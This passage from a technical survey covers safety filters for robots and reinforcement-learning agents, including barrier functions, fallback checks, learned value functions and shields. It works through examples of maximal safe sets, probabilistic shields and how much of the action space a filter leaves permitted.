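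| Set | Condition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Not in collision | d ≥ 0 | 100% |
| Maximal safe set | v ≤ 2√d | 83% |
| High-order barrier, both gains 1 | v ≤ d | 50% |
| At rest | v = 0 | 0% |

In 17% of the square, the robot hasn't touched the wall but can no longer avoid it. The high-order barrier forbids another 33%, although the robot could still stop before the wall from any of those states. The states in which the robot is at rest form a line, so they take up none of the square's area.

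The figures depend on which square is chosen. If the speed only goes up to 1 metre per second, the maximal safe set covers 96% of the region and the barrier set covers 75%. The gap between the two sets is therefore smaller for slow robots, which have short stopping distances.

Raising the barrier gain recovers some of the lost room, but the larger set may not be controlled-invariant, even if every state in it is safe. With a first gain of 2, the condition becomes v ≤ 2d, which covers 75% of the square and includes only states in which the robot can stop. This is not a safe set, because a robot 1 metre from the wall at 2 metres per second is on its edge, and even full braking takes the robot out of it. Half a metre from the wall, the robot is still moving at 1.4 metres per second, while the condition allows only 1. The robot will stop in time, but the filter can no longer find an action that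 satisfies the condition.

### Checking that a fallback still works

A filter can check at each moment whether the robot can still get to safety, instead of computing a large safe set in advance. *Model predictive shielding* generalises the simulated braking check from the first section by allowing any fallback policy in place of full braking. The policy must bring the robot into a small *terminal set*, such as the states at rest, and be able to keep it there forever.

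The filter has an implicit safe set, which consists of the states from which the fallback succeeds within the simulated time, or *horizon*. The size of this set depends on the fallback, the horizon and the terminal set. The next table shows this for the same square, again calculated for the wall example.

| Fallback | Horizon | Terminal set | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | At rest | 48% |
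| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | v ≤ d | 73% |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1 s | At rest | 83% |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 4 s | At rest | 47% |

With half a second to stop, the robot may not exceed 1 metre per second, however far away the wall is. A full second is enough for every speed in the square, so the filter recovers the entire maximal safe set from a terminal set with no area. A larger terminal set partly compensates for a short horizon, because the robot no longer has to stop before the horizon ends. However long the horizon is, a filter whose fallback brakes gently forbids every state in which only hard braking would avoid the wall, even if the robot can brake that hard.

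Gurriet starts from a *backup set*, which a *backup law* can keep the robot inside, and adds every state from which the backup law brings the robot to the backup set within a time T without breaking a constraint on the way. He proves that this larger set is safe. If the robot starts in it and follows the backup law, then at any later moment it is either in the backup set, where it stays, or will reach it in less than T. In both cases the robot is still in the larger set, so that set is invariant under the backup law.

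Gurriet also shows how to avoid abrupt switching. The filter calculates how a small change in the present state would alter the whole backup trajectory. It can then apply barrier inequalities to the points along that trajectory and use a quadratic program to choose the nearest permitted action. A computer can check only some of the trajectory's infinitely many points, so he adds a margin to cover the gaps. For example, if a robot moves at no more than 2 metres per second and the filter checks points a tenth of a second apart, no moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a check. The distance to an obstacle can change by at most 10 centimetres in that time, so a 10-centimetre margin is enough.

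In one example, a simulated pendulum with limited torque, longer horizons gave larger safe sets, and backup laws that reacted more strongly to deviations from upright generally did too. But longer horizons take longer to simulate, and the filter must finish within each control cycle.

*Predictive safety filters* go further by searching for a new plan in each cycle instead of relying on a fixed fallback. The filter looks for a sequence of N actions that obeys all limits, ends in the terminal set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. The robot carries out only the first action before the filter searches again. Wabersich and colleagues explain why, if the model is exact and one search succeeds, every later search does too. The filter can always form a valid plan by dropping the first action from the old plan and adding one at the end that keeps the robot in the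 terminal set.

They compared these methods on the pendulum from the first section, and each filter used its own safe set. The predictive filter's set grew with the horizon until it matched the maximal safe set. With a horizon of 20 steps, or one second, it was slightly larger than the set from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, but only because that calculation included the buffer ε. The barrier function's set and the predictive filter's set with a 2-step horizon were both smaller.

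The filters with the largest sets also changed the task controller's commands the least. The predictive filter did best with 20 steps and worst with 2. But they all changed the commands far more than an ideal filter given every future command. The ideal filter intervened for the first 1.8 seconds and then passed every command unchanged, because it had moved the pendulum to a place from which the later commands did no harm. The size of the safe set therefore explains only part of how much a filter interferes, and the rest comes from not knowing the controller's future commands.

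In this comparison, the predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computing time during operation than the other methods. A disturbance can push the robot into a state from which no valid plan exists. Filters then usually relax the limits and minimise the violation, but this does not guarantee that the robot returns to the safe set.

Fallback checks are particularly useful where nobody can compute a safe set beforehand. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The robot's sensors add to the space it knows to be free, and the filter rejects any action after which the robot could not stop inside that space. New observations only enlarge the space, so a braking manoeuvre that was safe remains safe. The robot treats everything it hasn't seen as an obstacle, which makes it slow around blind corners, but the guarantee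 does not depend on knowing what is behind them.

### Early braking without a smaller set

The high-order barrier excluded a third of the square, but it made the robot slow down early and smoothly. Using the value function V itself as the barrier can give the same smooth behaviour without shrinking the safe set. Hsu and colleagues note that this is valid in continuous time wherever V is continuously differentiable. That condition can fail when, for example, a robot drives straight at a pillar. Dodging left or right may work equally well, and V can have a kink where the better choice changes.

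Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by working in discrete time, where the filter compares values instead of differentiating them. They borrow the *Q-function* from reinforcement learning. Here Q(x, u, δ) is the value of taking a particular action u now, under the disturbance δ, and acting as well as possible afterwards. The filter permits the actions that satisfy

min_δ Q(x, u, δ) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the robot may use up at most a tenth of its remaining value in each step. At 1.5 metres from the wall and 1 metre per second, V is 1.25 metres, so the next state must have a value of at least 1.125 metres.

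A permitted action provably exists in every state of the maximal safe set, because the best available action guarantees a future value of at least V(x), and V(x) is never smaller than β(V(x)). The choice of β therefore affects how early the filter intervenes but doesn't shrink the set. Once the filter has V and Q, it doesn't need equations for the robot's motion, so it suits simulators that only return the next state, which are all that engineers have for many complicated robots.

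### Learned value functions

For a robot with dozens of state variables, V and Q have to come from a neural network. Oh and colleagues train one network to control the robot and another to disturb it, while a third, the *critic*, learns Q from the resulting motion. They update the disturbance network faster so that it keeps up with the controller. The filter will later evaluate many actions that the controller would never choose, and a disturbance network trained against only one controller may respond badly to them. They therefore train another disturbance network against many different controllers, and the filter uses its output as the worst disturbance instead of searching for one.

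The first test was a pendulum with two state variables, few enough that the true maximal safe set could be calculated on a grid. The learned safe set came close to this maximal set and was much larger than the sets of two hand-designed barriers. All three filters kept the pendulum upright in all 20 runs, so the learned barrier allowed the pendulum more room to move but was no safer in this test.

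The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push its body at any point with up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, the robot avoided failure in 16% of 50 runs. A least restrictive filter, which switched to a learned fallback at the last moment, raised this to 38%, and the learned barrier filter raised it to 100%.

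The least restrictive filter waits until the robot reaches the edge of the maximal safe set before intervening. This is harmless if the value function is exact, but a learned value function may put the edge in the wrong place, so that the filter intervenes too late for the robot to recover. Intervening earlier leaves time to correct such errors. The constant switching also kept the robot from making much progress, so the filter that should in theory interfere least was the more disruptive one in practice.

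The perfect score of fifty successes in fifty runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The pushes also came from the same disturbance network that the barrier filter uses to choose an action, so the filter could predict them. The least restrictive filter did not have this advantage.

#### What remains guaranteed

The theorem about the maximal safe set applies to the exact V and Q, so a filter with learned functions can't rely on it directly, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a weaker result for the case where no small change to the disturbance network's parameters would make its disturbances worse. In that case, an action that passes the test against this network also passes against all slightly altered versions of it. The result doesn't cover very different kinds of disturbance, and it still assumes that the values of Q and V are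 correct.

Derajić's networks learn only a non-negative correction, which he subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacles. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a state inside a detected obstacle, however inaccurate the network is. It may still include states from which the robot can't stop in time. In the wall example, a network that always returns a correction of zero would label the whole square safe, including the 17% in which a collision is inevitable.

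His training data initially came from grid calculations, which restricted the method to simple robot models. He later replaced the grid with a search over sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking or full acceleration. For control-affine robots whose action limits form a shape with flat sides, the best action at any moment is at one of the shape's corners, so the search only has to try the corners. This extended the method to systems with up to 13 state variables. The resulting functions are barrier candidates, because nobody has proved that they satisfy the barrier condition everywhere.

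A learned value can also measure something other than distance. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) argue that clearance is a poor guide to how well a robot withstands disturbances. They instead calculate the smallest total disturbance that would make the robot fail while it follows a fixed fallback policy. In the wall example, with full braking as the fallback, this is 2√d − v, the extra speed a push would have to give the robot to make it fail. A robot at rest 0.75 metres from the wall and a robot 1 metre away moving at 1 metre per second have the same clearance after braking, 0.75 metres. But the first can withstand a push of 1.7 metres per second and the second only 1.

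If failure requires a total disturbance of at least D, a robot that follows the fallback will not fail under any disturbance with a smaller total. A filter that switches to the fallback whenever the required total drops to D gives the same guarantee. This approach allows for short, violent pushes, whereas a fixed limit on the disturbance at every moment would have to allow for such pushes continuing forever. In simulations by So and colleagues, fixed limits led to more intervention for the same observed safety. The approach suits kicks and collisions better than steady wind, because the total from a constant force eventually exceeds any bound. The proof again covers only the exact function, and So and colleagues evaluate the learned version only by experiment.

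Engineers have two established ways to regain some assurance after training. They can test the learned function on many sampled cases and derive a statistical bound on how often it is wrong. This assumes that the robot will meet the same mix of conditions in operation as in the tests. They can also check the learned policy while the robot is running. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that use a learned fallback without assuming it is safe. Before passing an action, the filter simulates the fallback and confirms that it leads into a terminal set that engineers have separately shown to be safe. If this check fails, the filter continues with the last plan that passed.

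With this arrangement, a poor network makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe, provided the simulation covers everything that can happen to the real robot. To cover disturbances, the filter must track all the states the robot might be in, and their number grows with every simulated step. The check may then reject a fallback that would have worked, so the filter loses some of the safe set that the learned policy had gained.

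## Shields: safe action sets in models with finitely many states

If a model has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the maximal safe set exactly by removing unsafe states until none are left. A *shield* is a safety filter computed from such a model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces shields to 2015 work on games between a system and its environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

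### A game against the environment

As in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the calculation treats the environment as an opponent. In each round the robot picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the action could lead to. The robot loses if the game ever reaches a failure state. The computer solves the game as follows:

1. Start with all states outside the failure set.
2. Remove every state in which each action could lead to failure or to a state already removed.
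3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the maximal safe set of the finite model. In each of these states, the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system in the region. The size of a probability doesn't matter, so the shield blocks an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the region.

Suppose a robot is 0 to 4 cells from an edge and has a speed of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it lowers, keeps or raises its speed by one, within these limits, and then moves that many cells towards the edge. There are 15 states. At distance 0 and speed 2, even a braking robot moves one cell and falls, so the first pass removes this state. In every other state, some action avoids both the fall and the removed state, so the second pass removes nothing. The shield then permits these actions:

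| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lower, keep | lower | lost |
| 1 | all three | lower, keep | lower |
| 2 | all three | lower, keep | lower |
| 3 | all three | all three | all three |
| 4 | all three | all three | all three |

The 14 winning states have 42 state-action pairs, and the shield permits 33 of them. One of the nine it blocks is raising the speed when the robot is at distance 2 and speed 1. The robot would still be on the floor after that step, but at distance 0 and speed 2 it could no longer avoid falling.

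If the top speed is 3, the computer has to make another pass. The first pass removes three states, including distance 0 at speed 2. The second removes distance 2 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to distance 0 at speed 2.

In these examples, the robot's action alone determines what happens next. Now suppose the top speed is 2 again but the floor is slippery, so a moving robot may slide one cell further than intended. Distance 1 at speed 2 is now lost as well, and the shield permits only 24 of the remaining 39 pairs. It never lets the robot choose a speed of 2, even if the robot slides only rarely.

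On both floors, the shield permits braking in every winning state, so a robot can satisfy the shield by always braking, but it will make no progress. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that a shield alone cannot force an agent to reach its goal. A later section discusses this problem.

### The most permissive shield

The same robot can have many shields, including one that permits only braking. Merging any two, by permitting every action that at least one of them permits, gives another safe shield, just as the union of two safe sets is a safe set. Merging all possible shields gives the *most permissive shield*. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) define it as this union in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* and note that it is unique. The crossing-out procedure computes this shield.

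A shield is "most permissive" only relative to its model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every action their shield blocks could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far. The shield may therefore block actions that would be safe in the real environment.

Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The computer adds a record of the valve's recent positions to the state and solves a game with 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 2 litres a second may flow in before the valve can close again.

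According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to solve such a game is proportional to the number of states. That number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a system of several robots has many. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling therefore compute a separate shield for each robot. One of their examples is a line of ten cars, in which each controlled car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Without further assumptions, no shield exists for any controlled car except the rearmost, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it. All the shields exist if each is computed on the assumption that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's own shield ensures. In two case studies, this method reduced the computing time from hours to seconds.

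### Listing actions or correcting them

A *pre-shield* gives the task policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* corrects the action after the policy chooses it, like the filters in the earlier sections. At distance 2 and speed 1, for example, a pre-shield lists only "lower" and "keep", while a post-shield replaces "raise" with one of those two if the policy chooses it.

A pre-shield requires a policy that can work with a changing list of actions, while a post-shield works with any policy but requires its designers to decide which action replaces an unsafe one. A control barrier filter picks the permitted action nearest to the proposal, but a finite list of actions may have no natural measure of distance. The post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an arbitrary permitted action chosen in advance. They also suggest having the policy rank its actions so that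 the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

### Accepting some risk

On a slippery floor or in traffic, almost every action may carry some risk, so a shield that permits only risk-free actions would block nearly all of them. Designers may instead limit how often the robot fails, for example to at most 20% of its runs. The model is then a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities.

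The usual approach is a *δ-shield*, which compares each action with the safest one available. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate the lowest probability of a violation within the next k steps after each action, and block the action if this probability is too far above that of the safest action. The safest action always passes, so the robot always has a permitted action. They do the calculation between the robot's decisions, which avoids solving the whole model in advance. But the robot can still reach a state where every action is dangerous if the danger lies more than k steps ahead.

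Even with unlimited lookahead, a δ-shield doesn't enforce a limit on total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small model. Suppose a robot has to cross three stretches of floor. On each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of falling or a detour with no risk. The third stretch has a 10% risk whatever the robot does.

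A δ-shield with δ = ½ permits any action that at most doubles the lowest failure probability achievable from the current state. Each shortcut raises this probability from 10% to 19%, so the shield permits both. A robot that takes both has a 27.1% chance of falling, which is above the 20% limit. The shield checks each step separately and does not count the risk the robot has already taken.

### The impossibility theorem

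An ideal shield would keep the failure probability of every policy below the limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects the limit. For absolute safety, the most permissive shield does both. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states in which no shield can do both, even with memory.

Their counterexample for a limit of 50% has a start, two rooms, a failure state and a safe end state. From the start, the robot moves to the left or the right room with equal probability. Each room has a good exit, which leads to the safe end state, and a bad exit, which leads to the failure state.

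A policy that takes the bad exit in both rooms always fails, so the shield has to block the bad exit in at least one room, say the left one. A second policy takes the bad exit on the left and the good exit on the right. It fails half the time, which the limit allows, so the shield should not interfere with it. But in the left room, both policies have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield blocks both. The same argument applies if the shield blocks the bad exit in the right room instead.

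A policy's failure probability depends on what it would do in both rooms, but in any one run the shield observes only one of them. With absolute safety this doesn't matter, because a bad exit in one room violates the requirement whatever happens in the other. The merging argument also fails with a limit on failure probability. A shield that permits the bad exit only in the left room respects the limit, and so does one that permits it only in the right room, but merging them allows a policy that takes the bad exit in both rooms and so always fails.

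### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Each of the shields that Heck and colleagues propose gives up part of the ideal. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot observe it. It adds up how much riskier each choice is than the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. Once the next choice would take the total over the budget, the shield permits only the safest actions. On the three stretches of floor, the lowest possible risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, which leaves a budget of 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9 of these points. The second would add 8.1, so the shield blocks it.

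The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour wherever it cannot observe the policy. The highest possible risk on the three stretches is 27.1%, so the robot must first lower it by 7.1 points through safe choices. The shield therefore replaces the first shortcut with the detour, which lowers the risk by 8.1 points, and then permits the second shortcut. With either shield, a robot that always prefers shortcuts has a final risk of 19%.

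In the two-room example, the results differ much more. The optimistic shield permits the bad exit in each room, because that choice adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which equals the budget. It therefore permits a policy that takes the bad exit in both rooms, which always fails. In general, the optimistic shield permits every safe policy but doesn't enforce the limit. The pessimistic shield enforces the limit, but here it blocks both bad exits, which also rules out many safe policies.

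A *saturated shield* enforces the limit, and permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits the bad exit only in the left room, and another permits it only in the right room. A third permits the robot to take the bad exit with a probability of up to one half in each room. None is more permissive than the others, so someone has to choose between them.

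Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a record of the policy's choices, adding each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still respects the limit. The result depends on the order of the record, because an unimportant risky choice that comes early can use up the allowed risk and exclude a useful one later.

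This process can start without any record and extend the shield after each run, but the shield must not change during a run. If it did, the process could add the bad exit in whichever room the robot was in, and the shield would again permit the policy that always fails.

### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone deliveries on grids, and a battery-powered device that must serve requests. The table gives results for agents that pursue the task and ignore safety, with a limit of 20%. "Passed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The δ-shield variant limits the added risk instead of the ratio.

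| Model | No shield: failed | Absolute shield: passed | δ-shield: failed / passed | Built during operation: failed / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87.0% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% |

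The absolute shield prevented every failure but blocked 98% of the agent's choices in the corridor. The δ-shield had no effect in two of the models, and it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. On the large drone grid, it stayed below the limit while allowing more choices than the shield with a guarantee, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

The new shields also interfere more than necessary. In the corridor, the agent stays within the 20% limit without a shield, but the shield still changed about 6% of its choices. With a random agent on the small drone grid, the shield allowed no more choices than the absolute shield. This is probably because it permits risky choices only after histories it has already recorded, and a random agent rarely repeats a long history. A version based only on the current state allowed 81% of choices in that case instead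 of 72%, though it was often much more restrictive with other agents.

The method was fast enough, with even the slowest combination handling about 700 checks a second. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and the method assumes that all the model's probabilities are known exactly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this assumption by estimating a range for each probability from data and planning for the worst values in that range. Their guarantee then holds with a stated confidence. They also prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one, a result that seems to contradict the theorem.

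This is because their agent must give the shield more than an action. With each action, it also divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the two-room example, the agent must do this before it knows which room it will enter. It may assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both, because the average would then be 1, which is more than the permitted 0.5. The shield therefore works without assumptions about what the policy would do in the other room. However, this makes the shield somewhat less modular, because a finished policy or a human operator doesn't normally supply such budgets.

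### From a continuous robot to a finite model

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so designers have to divide its states into finitely many cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this with a rectangular grid. If at least one state in a cell can lead to a state in another cell, the tool treats the second cell as reachable from the first. It then solves the game on the cells. If the tool identifies the reachable cells correctly, the resulting shield is also safe for the robot's continuous motion.

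The shield is the most permissive one for the grid, but it may still forbid actions that are safe for the robot. The robot in the wall example can brake at 2 metres per second squared and chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second. Suppose each cell covers half a metre of position and half a metre per second of speed. One step of full braking lowers the speed by 0.2 metres per second, so some states in each cell move to the next cell nearer the wall without leaving their speed range. The grid therefore allows a path on which the robot brakes at every step but stays in the same speed range until it reaches the wall, and the calculation removes every cell.

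Finer cells reduce the excess stopping distance, but only gradually. With cells of 10 centimetres by 10 centimetres per second, and a separate cell for standing still, the shield requires 1.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, although the robot needs only 1 metre. The extra half metre comes from rounding, because each step of the calculation has to use the least favourable position in the cell.

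The shape of the cells matters too. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) argues that rectangular grids often fit a system's motion badly, and that a coarse grid can be enough after a change of coordinates. In the wall example, one could replace the distance to the wall with the distance that would remain after full braking. The edge of the maximal safe set then becomes a straight line that the grid can follow exactly.

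Other simplifications can make the shield unsafe instead of too cautious. For many systems, no algorithm can determine exactly which cells are reachable, so the Uppaal tool simulates the motion from a limited number of points in each cell. If it misses a dangerous transition, the shield may permit an action that it should block. More sample points make this less likely, and users can test the finished shield statistically. However, the proof applies only when reachability is computed exactly.

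To save computing time, users can also leave variables out of the grid. The tool then keeps those variables at their initial values. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs. But if users leave out the weight of a robot's load, the shield will use the same braking distance whether the robot is empty or full.

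## How much of the action space stays permitted

Suppose a robot can choose any velocity in the plane up to 1 metre per second, so its possible actions form a disc of radius 1. If h is the clearance d between the robot and an obstacle and the barrier gain is 1 per second, the barrier inequality limits the speed towards the obstacle to d, which cuts a slice off the disc. The rest of the disc is the safe action set, and its share of the disc is one measure of how much choice the filter leaves. The shares and counts below are simple calculations for examples like this one, except where a source is named.

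### One obstacle

With a clearance of 1 metre or more, the limit is no lower than the robot's top speed, so the filter permits every velocity. At half a metre, it removes the velocities that approach the obstacle at more than 0.5 metres per second. Let c be αd divided by the top speed. For c between 0 and 1, the permitted share of the disc is

1 − (arccos c − c√(1 − c²))/π,

which is about 80% for c = 0.5. At the boundary c is zero and half the disc remains. The robot may then move sideways or away at any speed, but it may not approach.

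A drone's action also includes a vertical velocity, and a seven-joint arm's action has seven components. Suppose the possible actions again fill a ball of radius 1, and the constraint limits the action's component along one direction to at most d.

| Clearance | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 m | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5 m | 80% | 84% | 93% |
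| 0.25 m | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| 0.1 m | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| 0 m | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The constraint removes a smaller share of the actions as dimensions are added. The squares of an action's components can add up to at most 1, so each component tends to be smaller when there are more of them. In n dimensions, the root-mean-square size of a component is 1/√(n + 2), which is 0.5 in the plane and 0.33 in seven dimensions. A smaller share of actions therefore approaches the obstacle at more than 0.5. At the boundary, however, the constraint removes half the actions in any number of dimensions, because the cut goes through the centre of the ball.

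This effect depends on the set of possible actions being a ball. Many arms limit the speed of each joint separately, so their possible actions fill a cube. If a constraint forbids the top quarter of one joint's speed range, 75% of the cube stays permitted, however many joints the arm has.

### What the gain changes

Gain and clearance enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the gain has the same effect as doubling the clearance. In the plane, with a clearance of half a metre, a gain of 0.5 permits 66% of the velocities, a gain of 1 permits 80% and a gain of 2 permits all of them. At the boundary, where the clearance is zero, half of the velocities are permitted whatever the gain.

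A high gain can permit a collision when the robot updates its velocity only at intervals. If it updates every tenth of a second, a gain of 20 lets a robot 4 centimetres from the obstacle approach at 0.8 metres per second, so it could travel 8 centimetres before the next update. The gain must not exceed 10 here, or the robot could move farther in one step than its clearance.

### Why safe action sets are often large

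Designers usually list few outcomes as failures. If the failure set contains only collisions, the filter need not restrict a robot in an empty room. If the designers also count any speed above 0.5 metres per second near a person as a failure, only a quarter of the velocity disc stays permitted near people, even where the robot has plenty of clearance.

A single barrier constraint also removes actions on only one side of a boundary. For a robot that sets its velocity directly and faces a stationary obstacle, zero velocity is always permitted, so at least half the disc remains. This minimum doesn't apply to robots that choose accelerations. In the earlier wall example, at 1.5 metres from the wall and an approach speed of 1 metre per second, the high-order barrier required braking at 0.5 metres per second squared or more, which left 37.5% of the range from −2 to 2 permitted. The emergency-stop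 barrier permitted 62.5% in the same state.

Distance also matters, because the constraint rules out no velocities until the robot is near an obstacle. On a 10 by 10 metre floor with one round pillar half a metre in radius, the pillar limits the velocity of a point-sized robot with a gain of 1 only within a metre of it, an area that covers about 6% of the free floor. Counting the four walls as obstacles raises the figure to about 43%, and increasing the gain to 4 lowers it to 11%. *From Words to Safety* (2025) applies the same principle to a robot that picks from a list of basic actions. Its filter removes actions that would use up too much of the current safety margin, so more actions pass when the margin is large.

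The size of the safe set is also partly a design goal. Ames and colleagues note that when engineers search for a polynomial barrier function by computer, they can set the search to maximise the set's volume. The reason, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), is that an overly restrictive set can prevent a learning agent from doing its task well. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) makes permissiveness a formal requirement. Its filter samples many possible continuations of the proposed action and overrides the action only if none of them is safe. If 1% of the continuations are safe, 500 independent samples have about a 0.7% chance of missing all of them.

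### Share and number

Suppose a robot chooses between 10 distinguishable actions at each of 200 steps, and the filter permits 8 of them every time. The shield for the small grid robot permitted a similar share, 33 of 42 state-action pairs. The filter would leave 8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, action sequences unchanged, which is only about 4 in 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sequences possible without it.

The tiny share is the probability that a robot choosing actions at random completes all 200 steps without a correction. On average, the filter would correct such a robot 40 times. The share doesn't predict how often the filter will correct a task policy, which doesn't choose at random and may never trigger the filter if it already avoids obstacles.

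The number of permitted sequences also depends on how finely engineers divide the actions. If they split each action into ten, the filter permits 80 of 100 actions and the number of permitted sequences rises to about 10³⁸⁰, but the permitted share stays the same. Many of these sequences differ only by a slight wobble and have the same result.

Still, a filter determines little of what the robot does. Even with two permitted actions per step, about 10⁶⁰ sequences remain. The filter fixes the robot's behaviour completely only if it leaves a single action at every step. Otherwise, the task policy determines which permitted sequence the robot carries out.

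### Several constraints at once

Safe action sets shrink quickly when several constraints apply together. A robot touching both walls of a right-angled corner keeps a quarter of its velocities, because each wall removes half and the walls are perpendicular. A drone that also touches the floor keeps an eighth. If a robot is at the boundary of k perpendicular constraints, it keeps 1 part in 2ᵏ. For an arm with each of its seven joints at one end of its range, this is 1 part in 128. Additional dimensions reduce the effect of a single constraint, but they also allow more constraints to apply at once.

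Clearance helps here too. Half a metre from both walls of the corner, the robot keeps about 63% of its velocities.

Opposing constraints can reduce the permitted share of the action space to zero without stopping the robot. In a corridor exactly as wide as the robot, the only permitted velocities are those along the corridor. These form a line, which has no area, yet the robot can drive in either direction at full speed. *Feasible Space Monitoring for Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana, Black and colleagues, 2023) measures the safe action set by its volume and points out that a volume of zero does not always mean the set is empty.

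### When no action remains

If the set is empty, the quadratic program that picks the nearest permitted action has no solution, and engineers call it *infeasible*. This can't happen inside the safe set for a robot that sets its velocity directly among stationary obstacles, because zero velocity satisfies every constraint, as *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) notes. According to *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025), if the motors have no limits, a solution always exists when the robot has only one barrier function or its model has no drift. With drift and several barriers, guaranteeing a solution requires a further condition.

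The zero-velocity argument fails when obstacles move. If a person half a metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, a gain of 1 requires the robot to retreat at at least 0.5 metres per second. Only about 20% of the disc satisfies this. If a second person approaches in the same way from the opposite side, no velocity satisfies both constraints.

Allowing for disturbances can have a similar effect. Suppose gusts may push the robot at up to 0.2 metres per second in any direction, and the filter must satisfy the inequality for every gust. With a gain of 1, no velocity is permitted between two walls if the clearances on both sides add up to less than 0.4 metres, even though the robot would fit through. *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) proves a similar result for a wheeled robot. If two obstacles are too close together, the program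 becomes infeasible somewhere on every path between them.

A robot with momentum can run out of permitted actions even when nothing else moves. Suppose a robot can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in any direction, and is 1 metre from each wall of a corner, approaching both at 2 metres per second. With full braking, it could just stop in time for either wall alone. Stopping for both requires about 2.8 metres per second squared along the diagonal, so the robot will hit at least one wall. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids such states by assuming a lower maximum deceleration for each obstacle from the start. For two perpendicular directions, it multiplies the maximum by 1/√2. In the corner, each barrier would then assume 1.41 metres per second squared, and the robot would have to start braking 1.41 metres from each wall instead of 1.

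*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) reports a simulation in which the task policy steered a quadrotor along a curved path through two of three round obstacles. With an acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared on each axis, the applied command differed from the task policy's in 41% of the steps. With a limit of 0.75, it differed in 57%, but the program always had a solution and the quadrotor stayed a millimetre outside the required clearance. With a limit of 0.5, the program had no solution in 352 of about 2,200 steps. In those steps, the simulation applied the task policy's own command, clipped to the acceleration limit. The quadrotor flew through an obstacle, passing within 30 centimetres of its centre.

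This run also had the smallest tracking error of the six that varied the acceleration limit, because the drone hardly left its planned path. The result depended heavily on the fallback for steps without a solution, which was a clipped command that ignored the obstacles. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control, lists a fallback for such steps among the requirements for a safety filter. As in the earlier wall examples, an empty set of permitted actions doesn't always mean that a collision is inevitable.

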